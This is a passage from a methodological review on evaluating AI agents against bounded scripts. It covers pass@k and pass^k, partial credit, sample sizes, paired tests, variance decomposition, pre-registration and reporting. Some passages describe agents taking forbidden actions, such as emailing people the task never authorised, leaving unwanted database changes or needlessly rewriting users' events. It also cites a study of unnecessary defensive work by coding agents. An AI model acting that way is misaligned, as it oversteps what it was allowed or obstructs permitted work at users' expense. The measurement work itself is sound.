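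Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, ran 19 models five times each on 467 tasks involving requests to simulated online services, again using the same harness for every model. The models' pass@5 (the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs) ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, a spread of 7 points. Their pass^5 (the share solved in all five runs) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, a spread of 44 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest pass@5 but ranked in the middle for consistency.

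Part of this contrast is arithmetic. If one model solves every task 80% of the time and another 90%, they are 10 points apart on average success, 26 points apart on pass^5 and almost level on pass@5. Raising success rates to a power widens the gaps between high rates, including gaps due to chance. To allow for this, Wan and colleagues simulated 19 equally reliable models and found that their pass^5 scores would still spread over about 7 points by chance. Most of the 44-point spread therefore reflects real differences.

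### Matching the score to the deployment

The relevant score depends on what happens to the output. Wan and colleagues call pass^5 the operationally relevant statistic because an agent that changes real records can't retry without consequences. That is right for some deployments, but too general as a rule.

Pass@k describes a system's performance only if its outputs are reliably checked before use. Suppose configuration B drafts up to four patches and submits the first one that a checker accepts. With a perfect checker, B fixes 98% of bugs. If the checker accepts every correct patch but also 30% of wrong ones, B fixes 86%, and nearly all the remaining bugs get a wrong patch that the checker accepted.

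Pass^k suits a system that does the same job many times with nobody checking. An agent that moves customers' appointments may get the same request 20 times a day, and its owner wants to know whether it will handle all 20. The calendar team, by contrast, needs each bug fixed only once. If its agent tries to fix 100 different bugs once each, the expected number of fixes depends only on its average success rate.

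Pass^k is not always the right measure, even when a team needs a long run of successes. Suppose the team picks four bugs at random and needs each one fixed on the first attempt. A fixes all four with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%, and B with probability 0.65⁴, or 18%, so B leads again. A's lead on pass^4 applies only to repeats of the same task. Pass^k may still help the team decide what to delegate, since A has a group of tasks that nobody needs to supervise and B has none.

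| Configuration and use | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Single call whose answer people use as it comes | Average success |
| Single call or fixed workflow that drafts several patches and selects one | Average success of the selected patch, with pass@k as an upper limit |
| Approval-gated execution | Average success of the whole run, refusals included, and the share of failures that the approver let through |
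| Full autonomy, each job once | Average success |
| Full autonomy, the same job many times unchecked | pass^k, where k is the number of repeats between checks |

The table does not justify scoring the two arms by different measures and then subtracting one score from the other. If both arms were copies of B, reporting pass@4 for the single call and average success for the agent would put the single call 33 points ahead. Dong and Shigida's main comparison of single calls with SWE-agent has this problem, because only the single calls had a judge to pick out a correct sample.

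The experimenter can compare both arms on the same scores if she treats the selector as part of its arm. A script that drafts ten patches and submits one is a single system, and each complete run either fixes the bug or doesn't. She can run the script several times and compute its average success and pass^k, as she does for the agent, then rank both arms by whichever score fits the planned use.

Achieving a headline pass@k in practice can require a selector that nobody has built. To match Kimi-K3's 93.9% in a product, a company would have to run the agent 20 times on separate copies of its database and recognise the copy with the right changes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had finished normally after changing some data, and the last tool response contained no explicit error, so a selector that relied on those signs would have accepted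 these failures. The 20 runs would also cost 20 times as much as one.

### Partial credit and harmful failures

Pass@k and pass^k require each attempt to be marked as a pass or a fail, but many graders award partial credit. Averaging partial scores can favour a configuration that never completes a task. If a script passes 70% of the checks on every task, and an agent passes all the checks on 60% of tasks and none on the rest, the script averages 70% and the agent 60%, even though the script completed no tasks. Partial credit is informative when a person will finish the work, but misleading when the output will be used as is. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tool use in product settings, requires exact changes and gives no partial credit. The best model tested, Kimi-K3, had a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%.

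Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, combine the two approaches. They give each run a score of

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery from errors),

and count it as a pass if the score exceeds 0.75. Safety drops to zero if the agent takes a single forbidden action, such as emailing someone the task never authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly higher average score than Claude Opus 4.6 on the tasks without images or video (81.4 against 80.4), but Opus passed more tasks in all three runs (70.4% against 67.8%). When Ye and colleagues made simulated services fail at random, pass@3 stayed nearly flat while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. A test that counted only the best of three runs would have missed most of the damage.

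Scoring forbidden actions as zero stops an agent from making up for harm with good work elsewhere. However, pass@3 and pass^3 still treat a run that deletes someone's calendar the same as a harmless run that achieves nothing, because both fail. Harm also undermines pass@k, which assumes that every attempt starts from the same state. Thinkingbox resets the database before each run, but 43% of the failed runs left unwanted extra changes. A company that retries on its live database could issue the same refund twice before getting it right.

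The simplest remedy is to count harmful failures separately, since pass@k and pass^k don't distinguish them from harmless ones. Suppose the calendar agent fixes 60 bugs but needlessly rewrites users' stored events in 5 of its 40 failures, while the script fixes 45 and does no harm. The agent's 15 extra fixes outweigh the 5 rewrites only if one rewrite does less harm than three fixes do good.

### Do rankings change when the model stays the same?

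Two studies report repeated success for the same model in two configurations. Both compare one agent with another, so they can't show how an agent would rank against a bounded system.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a repository, writing tests and reorganising code. Four models ran both in their vendor's harness, such as Codex or Claude Code, and in the minimal mini-SWE-agent.

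*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) compared two agents that were more alike. One investigated bugs through a shell, or command line, and the other used a debugger, a program that pauses running code so that the user can inspect it. The debugger agent also could not edit a file until it had successfully used the debugger, but the harness was otherwise almost the same. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified three times.

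| Model | Arm in the lead | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Vendor's harness | 5.5 points | | 0.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Vendor's harness | 3.0 points | | 2.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Vendor's harness | 3.1 points | | 1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Vendor's harness | 1.5 points | | 2.6 points |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Shell | 7.1 points | 6.2 points | 7.0 points |
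| GPT-OSS-120B | Shell | 16.4 points | 17.6 points | 16.2 points |

For each of the six models across the two studies, the same configuration leads on every score, but the size of its lead varies. GPT-5.4 succeeded more often in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent (43.5% against 38.0%), but its lead on pass^3 is only one task out of 284. If that pattern is real, Codex helped the model solve more tasks some of the time, but almost no more tasks reliably. That would help a team that reviews every patch but make almost no difference to one that leaves the agent unattended. However, most of the leads in *SWE Atlas* are small enough to be due to chance.

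With the configuration fixed, model rankings did flip between metrics in both studies. With the shell, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Ultra tied on average success at 56.7%, but GPT-OSS led on pass@3 (68.8% against 65.4%) and Nemotron led on pass^3 (47.4% against 44.8%). In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.4 on average success but trailed it on pass^3. Evidently, two models in the same harness can differ in how their success rates are spread across tasks. Two agent harnesses running the same model may be too similar for this to happen often, but a script and an agent differ much more.

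Repeated runs also help to show whether two arms complement each other. If the agent fixes ten bugs that the script missed, the team might want to keep both. But a second run of the script might have fixed some of those bugs too. Magnuson and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that at least one of two different arms solves a task as

1 − (1 − c₁/n)(1 − c₂/n),

where c₁ and c₂ are the arms' successes in n runs each. They compare its average over tasks with the pass@2 of each arm alone. In a single pair of runs, the debugger seemed to solve bugs that the shell could not. With all three runs, one attempt with each tool solved 60.3% of the tasks with Nemotron and 60.0% with GPT-OSS, while two attempts with the shell solved 62.7% and 64.7%. Most of the apparent specialisation was luck. Like pass@2, the formula assumes that someone can tell which of the two patches is right.

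Nobody seems to have published pass^k for an agent and a script that run the same model. Researchers who ran each arm several times and kept the result of every run can compute it without a new experiment. The precision of their estimate would depend on the number of tasks and runs.

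## How many tasks and runs are needed, and how should the results be analysed?

The calendar team's agent fixed 60 of 100 bugs, and the team's script fixed 45. Chance affects this 15-point lead in two ways. A different set of 100 bug reports could have produced a different lead, and so could repeating the runs on the same reports.

### Two sources of chance

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give each source its own term. If an arm attempts M tasks N times each, the variance of its average score is

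τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN).

Here p is the probability that the arm solves a particular task in one run, τ² is the variance of p across tasks, and E is an average over tasks. The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from random variation between runs. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the second, because N doesn't appear in the first.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but an analyst who treated the 400 runs as separate tasks would have reported 2.5. Random variation between runs alone accounted for an error of only 2.0 points, so most of the uncertainty came from having just 20 tasks.

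Random variation between runs is large enough to mislead. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Across ten repetitions of the same configuration, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make a model's responses repeatable, did not remove the variation. By the paper's calculation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each configuration, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

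Those numbers treat the 500 tasks as fixed. An experimenter can use them to plan a test of which arm is better on SWE-bench Verified, but not to work out how many tasks she needs to predict which will be better on new bugs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is an extreme case, with 52 runs per pairing on a single task. That design is good for studying how much identical runs differ, but it provides almost no evidence about other tasks.

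### The same tasks for every arm

Giving the agent and the script the same bugs ensures that neither gets an easier set. The experimenter can then subtract their scores on each bug, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this reduces the variance of the estimated difference between their average scores whenever both tend to score low on the same tasks.

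A paired analysis can detect much smaller gaps between models. *OpenGameEval* (2026) compares models on 84 game-programming tasks. For a typical pair of models, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected is 9.2 points with a paired analysis and 18.3 points with one that ignores the pairing. Without pairing, halving the detectable gap would take about four times as many tasks.

*NeutronGym* (2026), a test of scientific instrument design, directly compares an agent loop with a single attempt but loses the advantage of pairing results by task. Both arms ran the same tasks, but the paper treats the results as unpaired because the runs were separate. The shared task makes the results a pair, even though runs in different arms are always separate. The unpaired test is more likely to miss a real difference than to show a false one.

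### How many tasks a paired comparison needs

When each arm attempts every task once, the difference on a task is +1 if only the agent succeeds, −1 if only the script succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Let ψ be the share of tasks on which exactly one arm succeeds, and let δ be the true success rate of the agent minus that of the script. The squared difference is 1 when exactly one arm succeeds and 0 otherwise, so its mean is ψ and the variance of the difference is ψ − δ².

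If the agent had no true lead, the average difference over n tasks would have a standard error of √(ψ/n). The usual 5% test therefore requires an observed lead of more than 1.96√(ψ/n). Observed leads scatter around δ, and 80% of them will pass this threshold if δ lies 0.84 standard errors above it:

δ = 1.96√(ψ/n) + 0.84√((ψ − δ²)/n).

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

The 80% is the test's power, meaning the probability that it detects a real difference of that size.

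| Share of tasks on which the arms disagree | Tasks for a 10-point lead | Tasks for a 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 155 | 625 |
| 30% | 230 | 940 |
| 50% | 390 | 1,570 |

If success in the two arms were independent, arms with success rates of 50% and 60% would have different outcomes on half the tasks. The last row therefore also shows roughly how many tasks each arm would need if the two arms used separate sets of tasks.

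If the two configurations disagree on 30% of the calendar team's 100 bugs, the sample is just large enough to detect a lead of about 15 points. Such a lead means the 30 disagreements split about three to one. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, gives a matching figure from an exact calculation, in which a three-to-one split becomes detectable at about 30 disagreements.

With so few disagreements, an exact McNemar test is safer than the formula's bell-curve approximation. It gives the probability that fair coin flips would split the disagreements at least as unevenly as observed. If the agent alone fixed 23 bugs and the script alone fixed 8, that probability is about 1%.

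Some experiments include too few correctable errors to show a significant improvement, however well an arm performs. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) studied methods that check a model's answer and sometimes replace it. Such a method can gain only on tasks that the model first got wrong. To reach significance at the 5% level, an exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, because five would all fall in the same direction by chance 6% of the time. In one of Sethi's comparisons, the methods could correct at most four errors, so even a perfect method could not have produced a significant result. The same limit applies to a repair loop added to a script that already fixes 96 of 100 bugs, because only four remain to be fixed.

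Sethi also recommends recording how often the mechanism under test does anything. On 60 arithmetic problems, three of the checking methods never replaced an answer, so the comparison didn't test them. Before drawing conclusions about an approval gate, an experimenter should likewise check that the approver refused something.

### What common benchmarks can detect

Most agent benchmarks are too small to detect a 10-point lead. The task counts below come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). The last column is calculated from the formula, assuming 30% disagreement and one run per arm.

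| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest lead it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| CoreBench Hard | 45 | 22 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 50 | 21 points |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | 21 points |
| SciCode | 65 | 19 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 16 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 12 points |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 9 points |
| USACO | 307 | 9 points |

None of the benchmarks in the table has close to the 940 tasks needed to detect a 5-point lead. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a 3-point difference. The example contains an arithmetic error, because the assumed correlation would cut the variance by half, not by a third. Correcting this lowers the 969 to about 730, which is still more than any of these benchmarks has.

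Larger benchmarks do not always solve the problem. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that 11 of 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard had too few questions to meet the same 5% and 80% standards.

Money is the main obstacle to running enough tasks and repeat runs with agents. According to Ndzomga, a typical run of the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified costs $163, and one run of GAIA has cost $2,829. Ndzomga proposes testing only on tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44–70% of the tasks while largely preserving the ranking of agents. These tasks are useful for finding out which arm is better, since arms rarely disagree on tasks that everyone or no one solves. But the better arm's lead on them won't match its lead on the full benchmark, which a team needs to know to weigh an agent's benefit against its price.

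When tasks are scarce, repeated runs help up to a point. Miller's formula for K runs per task in each arm is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²,

where ω² is the variance of the true lead across tasks, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two arms' run-to-run variances. Suppose the arms disagree on 30% of tasks when each runs once, and two runs of the same arm disagree on 20%. Each σ² is then 0.10, and for a 10-point lead ω² is 0.09.

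| Runs per task in each arm | Tasks needed | Total runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 228 |
| 3 | 123 | 369 |
| 10 | 87 | 870 |

The comparison needs at least 71 tasks, however many times each one is run. A team with plenty of old bugs should therefore run each arm once on as many as it can afford. If a team has only 120 bugs, running each arm three times on every bug would be a good use of money and would also let the team estimate pass^k.

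### From runs to an interval

The basic analysis of repeated runs takes four steps:

1. For each task, average the runs within each arm.
2. Subtract the script's average from the agent's, which leaves one number per task. The mean of these numbers is the estimated lead.
3. Draw a new set of tasks of the same size at random, with replacement. Each drawn task brings all its runs from both arms. Compute the lead again.
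4. Repeat the third step 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a study of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, does this with 200 pairs of tasks and three runs per condition. *Lost in the Request* (2026) uses the same procedure for email agents when there are three runs per condition. It uses the exact McNemar test when there is only one run.

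Tasks can also be related. Ten bugs in the same date library are less informative than ten bugs in unrelated code, so the third step should draw whole groups of related tasks. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. *OpenGameEval*, whose 84 tasks share 11 game worlds, recomputed every overall interval with worlds as the unit, though intervals based on only 11 units are rough.

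A regression is more convenient when arms have unequal numbers of runs or the experiment includes several models. Let a be 1 for the agent and 0 for the script, and let P be the probability of success on task i:

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁a + uᵢ + vᵢa.

β₁ is the agent's typical advantage, uᵢ represents how easy the task is, and vᵢ represents how much more or less the agent helps on that task. The last two are random effects, which means that the regression treats them as draws from a bell curve and estimates its spread. Leaving out vᵢ is a common mistake. The regression then treats every extra run as new evidence about the agent's lead on tasks in general, which makes the interval too narrow.

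To test whether the effect of the arm depends on the model, the experimenter runs both arms with a second model and adds the terms β₂b + β₃ab, where b is 1 for the second model. If β₃ is zero, the agent multiplies the odds of success by the same factor with both models. A significant lead with one model but not the other doesn't show that the effect depends on the model, because the two leads may be nearly equal.

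Whether the agent's lead differs between two cases can depend on whether it is measured in odds or percentage points. Raising success from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and so does raising it from 90% to 95.3%. The regression compares odds, so it would show no interaction, although the agent adds 20 points in one case and about 5 in the other. A team that cares about the number of fixed bugs should compute both leads on each task, subtract one from the other and resample the tasks as before. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two leads takes about 450 tasks if the two arms in each pair get different results on 30% of tasks and the leads vary independently.

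### Where the variation comes from

An experiment with several models and harnesses can also show how much of the variation in scores comes from each. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues ran every pairing of their five models and five agent harnesses three times on each task, for 8,025 runs. They wrote the average score of model m in harness h on repetition s as

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ.

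μ is the overall mean, αₘ the model's deviation from it, and βₕ the harness's deviation. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of a pair's average after those three, and ε is the deviation of one repetition from that average. Because every model ran in every harness equally often, the sums of the squared parts add up exactly to the total variation.

| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
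|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Questions about long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Browser tasks | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

Wang and colleagues add the harness and interaction columns to get the harness's total share, which averages roughly 25%. Part of the interaction is probably noise. With five models, five harnesses and three repetitions, chance alone would produce an interaction share about a third as large as the repeated-run share. Chance would therefore account for 13% in the data workflows, almost all of the measured 14%, but only 4% in the patient histories, so the interaction there looks real.

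These shares can't be compared with the 0.3% that Dan and colleagues attributed to the harness on repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Dan and colleagues divided up the variation between individual runs, which includes differences in task difficulty. Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks first, which removes those differences and makes every other share larger. All five harnesses in Wang and colleagues' study run agents, so the results don't show how much variation a bounded arm would add.

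Zhang and colleagues, whose own grid gave a harness-to-model ratio of 7.8, caution that such measures describe only the chosen models and harnesses. To generalise to other harnesses, an experimenter should treat the tested ones as a sample and estimate the variance between harnesses in a mixed-effects model (a regression with random effects, like the one above). With two or three harnesses, that estimate will be very uncertain.

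In 2024, Miller separated the variance between tasks from the variance between runs. Milletarì and Kundu's hierarchical framework, which they say builds on established statistics, adds groups of tasks as a third level and gives exact formulas for the run-to-run error of pass@k and pass^k. The benchmark they analyse covers five kinds of business. A company that wants to predict performance in a sixth kind therefore has a sample of five, however many tasks and runs each kind contains.

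The framework also requires experimenters to specify whether they are estimating the score on a fixed benchmark or on all tasks of that kind. Enough runs can make the error in the first estimate as small as they like, but the second still has error from the choice of tasks. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample, though, and more runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative selection.

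### Decisions that can change the verdict

Whether crashed runs count as failures can change which configuration scores higher. Suppose the agent fixes 50 of 100 bugs and crashes on 15, while the script fixes 52 and never crashes. The script leads 52% to 50% if crashes count as failures, but the agent leads 59% to 52% if they are excluded. The same choice doubled the headline gap in Starace from 14 to 28 points.

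A run that exceeds its time limit, runs out of memory or produces unreadable output should count as a failure, because the arm being tested caused the problem. The arm does not cause an outage at the model provider, so a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of autonomy can repeat the affected runs, provided the rule for choosing which runs to repeat ignores their scores. A manager may prefer to keep those runs in the results, since outages will also interrupt the system she deploys.

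Reporting results both with excluded runs left out and with them counted as failures takes little extra work and shows whether the choice matters. In their tests of individual harness mechanisms, Wang and colleagues excluded 26 runs of GPT-OSS-120B because the software serving the model couldn't read its responses. When they counted those runs as failures, the measured benefit of showing browser tools directly fell from 15 to 12 points, but every significant effect kept its direction and remained significant.

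A related problem arises when the arms finish different subsets of tasks. Comparing only the tasks that both finished hides that one arm finishes less often. On two of their task areas, Wang and colleagues found that harnesses differed mainly in how often they answered. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points, while scores on the questions that every harness answered usually differed by 2 to 6. These shared questions can be a small and probably easy minority. For one model, they made up only 28 of 96 attempts at the clinical calculations. The main result should therefore be the score over all tasks, with the score on the shared tasks used to explain it.

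Picking the best of several arms after seeing the results inflates its lead. Four arms form six pairs, and if all four are equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level will find at least one false difference about a fifth of the time. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring the smallest of the six p-values to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every pair, not just those a researcher might choose to report. The safest remedy is to choose the arm on development tasks and measure its lead on new ones.

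An average across different benchmarks depends on how they are weighted. If the agent leads by 20 points on 50 browser tasks and trails by 5 on 500 coding tasks, it leads by 7.5 points overall when both benchmarks count equally, but trails by 2.7 when every task counts equally. *Lost in the Request* also warns that a percentage point means something different on benchmarks with different success measures. Reports should therefore give a separate result for each benchmark. An average is useful only if its weights match the work that a team expects to do.

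### What to fix before the first run

A pre-registered plan stops researchers from choosing among these options after seeing which one favours the agent. It should specify the main comparison, the score, the smallest lead worth detecting, and the numbers of tasks and runs. It should also define a failure and specify which runs the researchers will repeat, how they will group related tasks, and when they will stop testing. Adding tasks until the result becomes significant makes false positives more likely, unless the test allows for repeated looks at the data.

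The plan can also commit the researchers to a conclusion, as Santos did before the VAT pilot. *Qistas* builds one such rule into the software, which labels any part of the data with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and reports an interval but no test. Planning also improved the design, because a power calculation led the researchers to increase one set from 30 pairs to 50.

An experiment can be planned in advance and still be unable to answer its question. Sethi froze the protocol for 840 runs before seeing any results, but worked out only afterwards that some of the comparisons could not have succeeded. Small pilots of both configurations, on tasks kept out of the final test, would give a rough estimate of how often the two disagree and how many errors there are to correct.

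### What to report

- The exact model version and reasoning setting in every arm, and each arm's harness, including its tools, handling of old text, retries, checks, limits and approval rules
- How the experimenters chose the tasks, how many there are, and which ones are related
- The number of runs per task, and how many crashed, timed out or had to be repeated
- Tuning effort and spending for each arm
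- Each arm's score, and the paired lead with a 95% interval from resampling whole tasks
- The number of tasks that only the agent solved and the number that only the bounded arm solved
- The smallest lead that the experiment could reliably detect
- Results for each model and benchmark separately, with a test of whether the lead differs between models
- The lead with missing runs counted as failures and with them excluded
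- Every arm and comparison tried, the correction for multiple tests, and any departure from the plan
- The outcome of every run, so that others can repeat the analysis
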